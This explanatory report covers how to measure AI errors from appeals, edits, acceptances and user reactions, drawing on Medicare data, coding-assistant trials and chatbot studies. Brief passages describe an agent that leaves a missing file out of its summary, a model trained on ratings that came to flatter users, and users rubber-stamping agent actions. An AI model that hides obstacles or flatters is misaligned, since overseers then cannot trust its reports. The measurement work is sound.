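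American health insurance provides unusually large-scale data on reversed decisions. More than half of the members of Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, now belong to private plans known as Medicare Advantage. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

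Out of every 1,000 refusals, people appealed 115, and insurers reversed 93 and upheld 22. Nobody reviewed the other 885. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld refusal was right, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. The 81% reversal rate among appeals can't be applied to all refusals, since people may appeal mainly when they have a strong case.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports more recent figures for six large insurers with 69% of Medicare Advantage members. In 2025 they refused 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so a patient comparing two plans can't tell whether a 67% reversal rate comes from two appeals out of three or 20,000 out of 30,000.

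Rates also differ greatly between kinds of care. The inspector general of the US health department examined requests in June 2024 from 19 companies. Together they insured 29.3 million people, about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). The table shows the inspector general's figures for patients leaving hospital, as given in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and adds a calculation of how many refusals were reversed.

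| Care requested | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Insurers seem to have made far worse decisions about nursing facilities than about long-term hospitals if we look only at successful appeals, but the share of all refusals that they reversed differs little between the two. Neither figure is the error rate, because most patients in both groups did not appeal.

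A successful appeal does not prove that the first decision was wrong either. The doctor may have later supplied a document missing from the original request. Insurers may also reverse a refusal to avoid an outside review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal, the case automatically goes to independent reviewers, and if they disagree with the insurer, the plan's quality rating suffers. KFF suggests that if few people appeal, an insurer may prefer to reverse the refusals they contest and leave the rest in place. Private plans for Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes, have no such automatic review, and the large insurers KFF studied reversed only 47% of appealed refusals there. The lower rate fits the idea that insurers reverse refusals to avoid review, though the two schemes differ in many other ways.

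The inspector general nevertheless considers the 95% success rate a sign that insurers had refused some patients care they needed. Even patients who won had to wait. According to KFF, a refusal delayed care after a hospital stay by five or six days on average.

### What is known about AI's part

It is much harder to say how many of these refusals involved AI. naviHealth, a contractor owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, handled half of the requests for nursing facilities. The HHS inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that naviHealth refused 14% of these requests, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed.

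Families of UnitedHealth members are suing over nH Predict, an AI program from NaviHealth. They claim that UnitedHealth used the program to refuse care, although the company's insurance documents said that doctors and clinical staff would decide. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, published by Becker's, reports that the company calls this false. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the program works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2026). The court left for later in the case whether the program makes coverage decisions.

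According to the court, a Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusals of post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the program nH Predict in 2019. Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) says UnitedHealth's refusal rate rose every year while the company was automating its process. This timing counts against UnitedHealth, but it can't separate the effects of the contractor and the program because the company adopted them together.

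Other figures suggest that the program is not the whole explanation. NaviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term hospitals and 68% of those for rehabilitation hospitals, according to Becker's in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Insurers and other contractors refused such requests less often. Yet an employee swore, in a statement the court accepted, that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either kind of hospital. Something else, such as naviHealth's guidelines or the mix of patients, must explain the high rates there, and it could also explain some of the refusals for nursing facilities.

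The inspector general recommends that the agency that runs Medicare regularly collect data on each request, including the type of care and the contractor. To learn what part AI played, the agency would also need to know whether a program made a recommendation, what it was, and whether the human reviewer agreed. Investigators could then compare appeals of refusals that a program had recommended with appeals of other refusals.

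In a trial that began in January 2026, traditional Medicare uses AI to help review requests for certain services in six states. Some doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous", according to *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). Their complaints are good evidence of the burden on them, but measuring the rate of wrong refusals would require checking decisions that nobody complained about.

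### A rule for the helpdesk

The helpdesk needs a rule for deciding which of the month's 8,000 changed categories are probably errors and which harmed a customer. Harm means a wrong answer or a delay of at least a day.

The rule should count a change by any staff member who had the customer's message open, including someone on the team that received the misfiled ticket. It should exclude a change that follows a new message from the customer, because the assistant had not seen that message when it chose the category. It should also exclude bulk changes, such as when the company splits billing into two categories and a supervisor moves 500 old tickets at once. If a staff member tries another category and restores the original within two minutes, the category ends up unchanged, so the ticket is not among the 8,000.

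For the time limit, the hospital research suggests starting with 30 minutes from exposure. But a staff member who corrects a category within 30 minutes of seeing it has usually done so before the customer notices anything. Later changes include tickets that spent a day with the wrong team, so the helpdesk should count them separately instead of discarding them. The results might look like this, with invented figures that match the earlier total of 6,000 wrong categories among the 8,000 changes:

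| Type of change | Tickets | Wrong category | Positive predictive value | Customers harmed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Within 30 minutes of exposure | 5,000 | 4,500 | 90% | 100 |
| Later, with no new message | 1,250 | 1,000 | 80% | 500 |
| After a new message, or in bulk | 1,750 | 500 | 29% | 50 |
| Total | 8,000 | 6,000 | 75% | 650 |

The early changes are the best source of wrong examples for engineers to study. But managers who looked only at those would miss 550 of the 650 harmed customers. Adding the later changes raises the number of wrong categories found from 4,500 to 5,500 and lowers the positive predictive value only from 90% to 88%. The last group isn't worth including, but the team should occasionally check some of it in case the exclusions are too broad.

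The team would check a random sample of perhaps 200 tickets from each group to estimate how many were given the wrong category and how many customers were harmed. It should ask staff about a change on the day it was made and tell them that it is testing the assistant. A reviewer would then read the original message and decide whether the assistant had chosen the wrong category. With 200 tickets, an estimate of 90% would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

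Customers can't see the category, but the helpdesk could let them dispute a reply by including a link to ask for another person to look at the problem within 14 days. Suppose staff send 60,000 of the assistant's drafts in a month, customers dispute 900, and reviewers side with the customer in 540 cases. If the customer supplied a missing fact in 180 of those, only the other 360 are evidence that the original reply was wrong. Reviewers should record whether a fact was missing or the reply was wrong, because the company would address the first by asking customers better questions and the second by correcting the assistant or the way staff check its drafts.

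The team should repeat these checks whenever it changes how people reverse an action. If disputes doubled to 1,800 after it moved the dispute link from the bottom of the reply to the top, the increase could have come from more customers finding the link rather than from worse replies.

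## When users accept or approve what the system does

Most of the helpdesk assistant's categories meet with no objection, but that includes the 9,000 wrong ones that staff leave unchanged each month.

People accept outputs for many reasons besides quality, and the log records every acceptance the same way. A programmer may accept forty lines of code because fixing them looks quicker than typing new ones, and then rewrite thirty. Someone who has clicked "approve" all morning may click again without reading. A person who asked for help because they don't know a programming language may not be able to judge the answer well.

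Much of the evidence comes from coding assistants, programs that write whole files on request or suggest code as a developer types. Developers usually keep every version of their code, so a team can check weeks later what happened to an accepted suggestion.

### Accepted, kept and rewritten code

The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the number of suggestions users accept divided by the number they see. It is available within seconds, and a sudden fall can alert engineers to a broken release. But it doesn't account for the time users spend on suggestions they reject. A developer who reads and dismisses six suggestions before accepting the seventh may have lost more time than the seventh saves.

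Retention is the share of accepted text that is still in place after a set delay. A team can also track rewriting, the share that somebody has since changed, and count separately the changes that repaired a fault. Suppose the helpdesk company's own developers use a coding assistant that shows them 10,000 lines in a month (these figures are invented too):

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it misses |
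|---|---|---:|---|
| Acceptance rate | 4,000 lines accepted out of 10,000 shown | 40% | Everything that happens after the click |
| Retention after 30 days | 2,400 lines unchanged out of 4,000 accepted | 60% | Faults that nobody has found |
| Rewriting to repair a fault | 600 lines repaired out of 4,000 accepted | 15% | Faults that nobody has found or had time to repair |

Developers changed or deleted the other 1,000 accepted lines for reasons such as a change of plan.

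Retention measured after an hour mostly reflects the developer's own tidying. After a month, it also reflects faults that colleagues and tests have found, as well as changes unrelated to quality. The team can account for these unrelated changes by comparing the assistant's lines with lines that people wrote themselves in the same files. If only 62% of the human-written lines survive the month, a 60% survival rate for the assistant's lines is not a concern.

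Retention is also a poor guide to how serious a fault was. A developer who corrects "less than" to "less than or equal to" may change one character in a thousand, so retention is 99.9% for a function that gave wrong results. A formatting tool can alter every line without changing what the code does. Some faulty code also survives because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

Counting repairs comes closer to counting errors, but a repair is counted only if somebody finds the fault and records what they were fixing. A team with no time for maintenance would make fewer repairs, so its assistant would look better.

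Companies that sell AI tools often report usage or output rather than acceptance. Young explains that Microsoft's dashboard for Copilot, its office assistant, counts anyone who has deliberately used it once in the past 28 days as an active user. A "power user" has used it in at least nine of the past twelve weeks and averages at least 15 actions a week. Someone who requested 15 drafts every week and threw them all away would still count as a power user.

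According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who adopted a mode with fewer interruptions produced about 25% more pull requests (sets of changes that a developer proposes adding to the shared code). Those customers chose the mode, so they may already have been more productive. Becker, Rush and colleagues also point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that developers with AI may write wordier code or split one job into several pull requests. Either would raise the count without more work getting done.

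Activity can increase while the amount of finished work falls. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the company CircleCI analyzed 28 million runs of the automated processes that build and test code. Activity rose by 59%, but the median team's activity fell by 7% on the main branch, which is the shared version of the code. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. If a few very active teams account for much of the 59% rise, the contrast within a typical team would be smaller.

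### Developers who felt faster

A more direct test is to fix the tasks in advance and measure how long they take. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity (2023)* did this for GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Programmers had to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and Copilot sped them up by 56%. But Becker and colleagues consider the task unlike most software work. The programmers could see the tests their code had to pass, and the model had probably trained on many similar programs.

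Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied more realistic work. In early 2025 they recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed tasks that needed doing, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in.

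Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Because the trial was small, the slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

These developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to estimate because they never did the same task both with and without AI.

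The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they had made major changes to clean up its code. In the screen recordings that the researchers analysed, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI outputs and 4% waiting for them. Many kept using Cursor anyway, and some said that working with AI took less effort. A high rate of returning users may therefore mean that a tool makes work easier without making it faster.

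METR (2025) considered its conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than its conclusion that AI slows developers down. A later trial supports that caution. METR began it in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR, 2026). Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

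METR considers even these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. If developers held back the tasks on which AI helps most, the true time saving is probably larger than the estimate. METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say by how much.

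Asking people directly still gives much higher figures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. Both answers could be right, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise not have bothered with, such as building an interactive display of their data. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain.

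METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the trial. In a separate analysis of transcripts from seven of them, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they gave it. METR treats this as a loose upper limit on the real gain, since people choose which tasks to give an assistant.

The helpdesk's test, which hides drafts on random tickets, can avoid part of METR's difficulty. If the software picks the tickets before anybody opens them, and analysts count every one, staff can't keep tickets they would hate to answer without a draft out of the test. Staff opinions would still show whether people like the assistant, but they are a poor measure of how many minutes it saves.

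### Approving and interrupting agents

Agents are AI systems that use tools to act, for example by running code or sending messages. A user makes one decision about a suggestion, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, and the user can approve each one, let the agent run and interrupt it, take over and finish the job, or reject the changes at the end.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how these habits change with experience of Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it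 stops.)

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users who check every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, more interruptions can mean better supervision, because users have to be watching to know when to interrupt.

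The figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. People who dislike handing over control may stop using the product before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which leave more time in each turn for something to go wrong. Comparing interruptions per hour of the agent's work would be fairer.

A count of interruptions can also include both failures and successes. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions for Anthropic and found that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had received enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the result. Engineers could separate failures from successes by checking whether the user kept the agent's work or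 deleted it.

Fewer interventions can also mean that the system has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions alone would not have shown whether the agent had improved or the staff had stopped paying attention.

Approvals are even harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and Anthropic suspects that many do so by reflex. The rate alone doesn't show whether they do, because if 97 of every 100 requests are safe, a user who judges every request correctly and one who refuses three at random both approve 97%.

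Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a plainly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work, though they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with its automatic check.

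Users seem to review larger decisions more carefully. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some rejected plans only reflect a preference for another approach, but users who reject that many are evidently reading many of them. A company may get better supervision by asking for approval less often and covering more in each request.

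In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Safe actions no longer trigger an approval request, so approval rates from before and after the change cover different kinds of action. Even before August, users weren't asked to approve many actions, because a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The interaction record should therefore show whether a person, a standing rule or an automatic check let each action through.

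### Obstacles that users don't hear about

A careful user can still accept bad work if the agent doesn't mention an obstacle that kept it from finishing the task.

Suppose a helpdesk manager asks an agent to summarise a year of complaints from twelve monthly files, and the file for June is missing. If the agent summarises the other eleven without mentioning the missing file, the summary looks complete and the manager accepts it. Engineers cannot tell from the acceptance whether the manager would have been content with eleven months.

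The software's own log should still contain the failed attempt to open the file. Engineers can search for tasks where the log has an unresolved error that the agent's final message doesn't mention, and they can display such errors beside the message. If managers then reject 20% of these reports instead of 3%, many of the earlier acceptances were due to the omission.

### Whether anyone was meant to check

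Young proposes recording the outcome of each piece of an agent's work. The agent may have completed it without review or passed it to a person by design, or a person may have reviewed and accepted it, overridden it, or abandoned the task midway.

When an agent completes nearly every task with few handovers and no overrides, it may be working well, or staff may have stopped examining its work and be letting errors through. Young calls the second pattern rubber-stamping. Its warning sign is a high rate of completion without review while the rate of review falls.

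Accepting output without checking it is a problem if the company intended staff to check it. The helpdesk wants staff to read every draft before sending it, so sending one unread is a failure of the process even if the draft is right. It doesn't expect staff to check every category, so unchecked categories are normal, and the company has to rely on its audit sample to find the errors in them.

Usage counts can understate or overstate how much people rely on an agent. People who hand it whole jobs give it fewer instructions, so they look on a usage chart like people who are losing interest. Staff who keep asking an agent for work and then replace good results with their own look like enthusiasts, even though they still do the work themselves.

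Young, a consultant, has neither built nor tested this part of the proposal. Software can recognise an override only if it links a person's later action to the agent's earlier output, and many systems don't record that link. Nobody has published figures on how often each of the five results occurs, so a company would have nothing to compare its own numbers with.

### Checking for over-reliance

The team can easily check how long staff spend reviewing drafts. A 150-word draft takes about 40 seconds to read, so someone who sends one five seconds after it appears can't have read it properly. A long review time doesn't show that they did read it, since a draft may stay open while somebody answers the phone. A few long calls would also raise the average, so the team should track the share of drafts that staff send faster than anyone could read them. It should calculate this share separately for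 each kind of reply, because five seconds may be enough for a standard two-line confirmation.

*Measuring What Matters* (Nkoom, 2026) suggests two more signs of misplaced trust for websites that use AI to recommend homes. Buyers may accept most recommendations but rate the homes poorly after visiting them, or they may accept most recommendations but rarely open the explanations. Nkoom considers the second sign the most reliable quantitative signal of misplaced trust, but presents no data to test this. Some buyers may skip the explanations because they can decide from the photographs and price.

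The most direct check is to find out how often people accept outputs that are wrong. Return to the month in which staff saw 140,000 drafts and used 56,000. Reviewers had found that 30% of the 84,000 unused drafts were wrong. Now they check a random 400 of the used drafts and find 24 errors, or 6%. Applied to the whole month, these rates give:

| | Drafts staff saw | Drafts staff used | Share used |
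|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 111,440 | 52,640 | 47% |
| Wrong | 28,560 | 3,360 | 12% |
| Total | 140,000 | 56,000 | 40% |

Staff were four times as likely to use a right draft as a wrong one. The 12% is based on only 24 errors, so the true figure is probably between 8% and 16%. A team that used 41% of right drafts and 36% of wrong ones would also have an overall rate of 40%, but it would send customers about three times as many errors.

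Such a team would not be unusual. Young cites controlled studies in which clinicians' susceptibility to incorrect advice ranged from 27% to 42%, depending on their expertise.

Reviewers should also note whether the staff member could have caught each error. A wrong refund amount is easy to spot with the invoice open, but a mistake about consumer law may not be. If staff could have caught 15 of the 24 errors, the company might prevent those by giving staff more time or highlighting the figures to compare. Closer reading wouldn't help with the other nine, so the company would have to send such replies to a specialist.

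An audit sample will contain few examples of rare but dangerous errors. To test whether staff catch them, the helpdesk could plant known errors in a few drafts, as Anthropic did with commands, and have the software stop the reply if somebody presses "send". The helpdesk should tell staff about the tests in advance and report results only for whole teams. It should also spread the tests over the working day, since Anthropic's testers missed more as their sessions went on. The planted errors should be about as hard to spot as real ones. For example, a refund that is wrong by ten dollars would show whether staff had compared the draft with the invoice, while almost anyone who glanced at the draft would catch a refund of a million dollars.

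## What conversations with an assistant reveal and hide

Software can log whether helpdesk staff send, edit or delete an AI-drafted reply. But a customer who asks a chatbot when a refund will arrive only reads the answer and then writes another message or leaves, so the company has to judge the answer largely by the customer's next message, if there is one.

Suppose the company now lets customers chat with the assistant directly. (The chat and its figures are invented, like the rest of the example.) Most reactions have an obvious meaning, but each could also mean something else:

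| Customer's next move | Obvious meaning | Other possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the assistant: "No, I paid by card" | The assistant got a fact wrong | The customer had left the fact out |
| Asks the same thing in other words | The answer missed the point | The customer has a second order with the same problem |
| Complains: "This is useless" | The answer was wrong or unhelpful | The answer was right, but the customer dislikes the refund policy |
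| Asks for more detail | The answer left something out | The answer was good enough to act on |
| Says thanks | The problem is solved | The customer is being polite, or believes a wrong answer |
| Leaves without a word | The problem is solved | The customer has given up |

People often object later in a conversation. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 public conversations with chatbots. In the later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, and little of it was positive. *PersonaForge* (2026) searched sessions with AI agents for words typical of corrections and found that users pointed out an error in 38.7% of the sessions with several user messages.

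Praise is much rarer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in 1.25% of user messages and explains that people often end the conversation once they are satisfied.

### Labelling reactions with a language model

A company with thousands of chats a day can't have people read them all, so it uses a language model to label users' reactions. Simple rules can first select which messages the model checks. In *UXBench* (2026), a program flags messages that arrive too soon for the user to have read the answer, contain typical phrases of complaint, or repeat most of the previous message. A language model then checks the flagged messages.

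*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied about 36,000 messages that 372 Google developers sent to a coding assistant over nine weeks. A language model rated the mood of each message after the first in a conversation, from extremely negative to extremely positive, and the researchers used the rating to judge the assistant's previous answer. The model often mistook pasted error reports for anger, so the researchers also used a model to pick out the developer's own words. The final ratings were negative for about 7% of all messages and positive for 1%.

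To check the labels, two of the researchers read 50 messages from each category. The model's label matched their judgement 75% of the time overall, with 85% for negative messages and 75% for neutral ones. The model had labelled about 27,000 messages neutral, so if a quarter of those contained a reaction, it missed nearly 7,000 reactions and flagged fewer than 3,000. Fifty messages are too few to be sure of the error rate, but a team that checks only the flagged messages would not find any missed reactions.

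Raw agreement can also make a labeller look better than it is. If nearly all messages are neutral, two people who label everything neutral without reading it will agree nearly always. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

When two members of Liu's team labelled the same conversations for whether a message contained feedback, their agreement had a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, found only 36% of the messages that the researchers had labelled as feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged had that label. Newer models would probably find more, but no model can reliably match people's labels where the people themselves disagree.

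### Satisfaction with ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and university economists, is the largest published attempt to infer satisfaction this way. The researchers sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. GPT-5 then labelled each interaction good, bad or unknown, based on signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in what the user wrote next. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by the following summer.

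The researchers compared these labels with human labels of public conversations and with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Messages in which people asked for information or advice did better than other messages on both the labels and the ratings. This agreement is some reassurance about broad comparisons, but it doesn't show that the label is right for any one message.

The comparison with human labels is weak. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study's methods, reports that the comparison used only 149 conversations and that the human labellers agreed only slightly with each other on interaction quality (a kappa of 0.13). OpenAI also kept the instructions for the automated quality labeller private, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

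The rising ratio could still reflect better answers, since the same model labelled the whole period. But the ratio varied by subject, from above seven for chitchat, role play and personal reflection to 1.7 for requests involving images and other media. A change in what people use ChatGPT for could therefore move the overall ratio even if no answer got better or worse. The company in the example would have the same problem if customers started asking about opening hours more often than about lost refunds.

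### Praise and complaints as a guide to quality

Even a correctly labelled reaction may be a poor guide to the quality of an answer. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, some users praised a chatbot for not refusing an improper request, and others used praise to coax it into harmful tasks. Training a model to repeat whatever users praised would teach it to comply with such requests more often.

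Complaints are more informative but hard to learn from. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn negative feedback. It saw the feedback for one set of rewrites and only the original request for the other. They did this with conversations from two sources and trained two small models on each set, which gave four comparisons. The models trained on rewrites made with the feedback scored higher in three of the four comparisons on a test of short questions, but lower in all four on a test of longer and harder questions. One explanation the researchers offer is that the harder questions came with clear instructions, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow instructions less closely.

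An outside reader may also judge a conversation quite differently from the person who had it. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant on Amazon's Alexa that guided people through recipes and household repairs. Three annotators read 100 transcripts and guessed how satisfied each user had been. With ratings grouped as positive or negative, the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time but with the users only 61% of the time, a kappa of 0.22. The annotators also gave lower ratings, averaging 2.7 out of 5 compared with the users' 3.4.

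A language model that labels transcripts is in the same position as those annotators. It may flag a mistake the user missed, and it may also label a conversation a failure when the user got everything they wanted.

### Who gives ratings

Asking users directly would avoid the guesswork if enough of them answered. The Google developers could rate any answer thumbs up or down, and did so for about 200 of the 36,000 messages, or 0.6%. Only 32 messages had both a rating and a positive or negative mood label. The ratings and labels were clearly associated, but 32 messages are too few to establish much about how often the mood label is right.

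Prompting users helps to collect feedback. The Alexa assistant asked for a rating at the end of the conversation, and users gave one in 16.7% of 30,000 conversations. Ferreira and colleagues had already excluded conversations of fewer than three turns, so the data leave out people who gave up at once. The ratings clustered at 1 and 5, which suggests that users mostly gave them when they felt strongly. Users who finished a task gave 4.17 on average, compared with 3.05 for those who never started one.

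People also rate chatbots more generously than they describe them. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer asked people about a chat they had just had. Many gave the chatbot a perfect 5, but their interview answers were noticeably less favourable.

The design of the feedback buttons also limits what users can report. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed users of ChatGPT and concluded that ChatGPT's feedback features encourage simple, frequent comments on performance. A customer can use a thumbs-down to show that an answer about a refund was bad, but not that the date was right and the tone was rude. OpenAI used such ratings to train the version of GPT-4o that flattered people.

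### A study of 100,000 conversations

Complaints and ratings together cover a small part of what happens in a chat. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how much these signals miss. They used WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish the logs. Potts and Sudhof randomly sampled 100,000 of the English conversations, after excluding sexual content, attempts to trick the model, and chats that the AI had refused at once.

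They labelled the conversations in two stages. In the first, three newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) checked each conversation turn by turn for 63 signals. Fifty concerned the AI, such as a factual error or a contradiction, and 13 concerned the user, such as frustration or a repeated request. In the second stage, Opus received only a short report of the signals and how far the three models had agreed on them, and used it to label whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted.

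| Result | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visible failure: the user noticed and reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible failure: the user gave no sign of noticing | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems and not others | 5,557 | 9% |
| All failures | 62,557 | 100% |

Three kinds of invisible failure were far more common than the rest. In the most common, the user stopped writing with the problem apparently unsolved. In the second, the AI gave a plausible answer to a question the user hadn't quite asked. In the third, the AI confidently gave a wrong answer and the user accepted it. Each of the three was more common than all visible failures combined. In rarer kinds, the AI drifted off the subject, repeated itself despite corrections, contradicted itself, or recovered only partly from a mistake.

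### Testing the 79%

The headline figure depends heavily on short conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user wrote only one message, and someone who writes once has no chance to complain in the chat. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with several turns, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%.

Judging by the study's numbers, one-message conversations probably account for most of the invisible failures, although the researchers argue that they don't. The 13,189 visible and mixed failures must nearly all come from longer conversations. If they make up half of the failures in those conversations, the other half is about 13,000 invisible failures, which leaves about 36,000 in one-message conversations. A separate part of the study found failures in 41.7% of a sample of one-message conversations. At that rate, one-message conversations would contain about 26,000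 invisible failures, still more than half of the total.

It is also uncertain how many of the invisible failures were real. The researchers each read 100 conversations while working out the categories, but the agreement they report is between models. Opus and GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.84 on whether a conversation had failed and how visibly when they worked from the signal reports, but only 0.62 when they read the conversations themselves. Two readers of the same short report are likely to agree even if the report is wrong.

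The most common label, for users who walk away, is also the weakest. Its definition requires an unresolved goal and an inadequate last answer, so an abrupt ending alone shouldn't count. But the definition also treats the lack of a further message as a sign of failure, even though satisfied users stop writing too. Working from full conversations, the two models agreed on this label only 49% of the time, compared with about 39% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.16. With the shared report, the kappa rose to 0.81.

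In the first stage, the models were better at recognising what users did than at judging the AI. Their kappa was 0.81 for positive feedback from the user and 0.70 for a correction, but 0.49 for a factual error by the AI. Estimating invisible failures depends on judging the AI, because by definition the user gives no sign of them.

Potts and Sudhof also tested whether newer models still fail invisibly. They took 2,000 one-message conversations, had Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer the original questions, and labelled the results as before. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Almost all of the remaining failures were invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers and could object to them.

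The fall itself is better evidence. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 were partly marking their own work, and a model that gets a fact wrong when answering will probably miss the error when marking. But GPT-4.1, which did no marking, also came in under 10%. The newer models didn't improve in every way. The markers judged that 28% of Sonnet's answers went beyond the request, up from 17% of the original answers, though their agreement on this signal was barely better than chance.

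People who kept talking to ChatGPT did not object to about half of the failures that the models found. Users seem to object more when they can test an answer, since visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where people can run the code. The helpdesk can expect to hear much more about a broken login link than about a wrong statement of a customer's legal rights.

### Good abandonment

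Web search engines had silent users long before chatbots did. Their engineers used to count a click on a result as a success and a search without a click as a failure. Then search engines began to show answers such as the weather, a definition or a football score at the top of the page, so people could get what they needed without clicking, which researchers call "good abandonment". *Why Don't You Click* (2021) cites an early study of search logs which found that a large share of abandoned searches were good ones, especially on phones. *The Anatomy of Relevance* (2015) adds that many people had meant from the start to find the answer on the results page. Most chatbot answers are also complete on the screen, so a silent exit from a chat is about as ambiguous as a search without a click.

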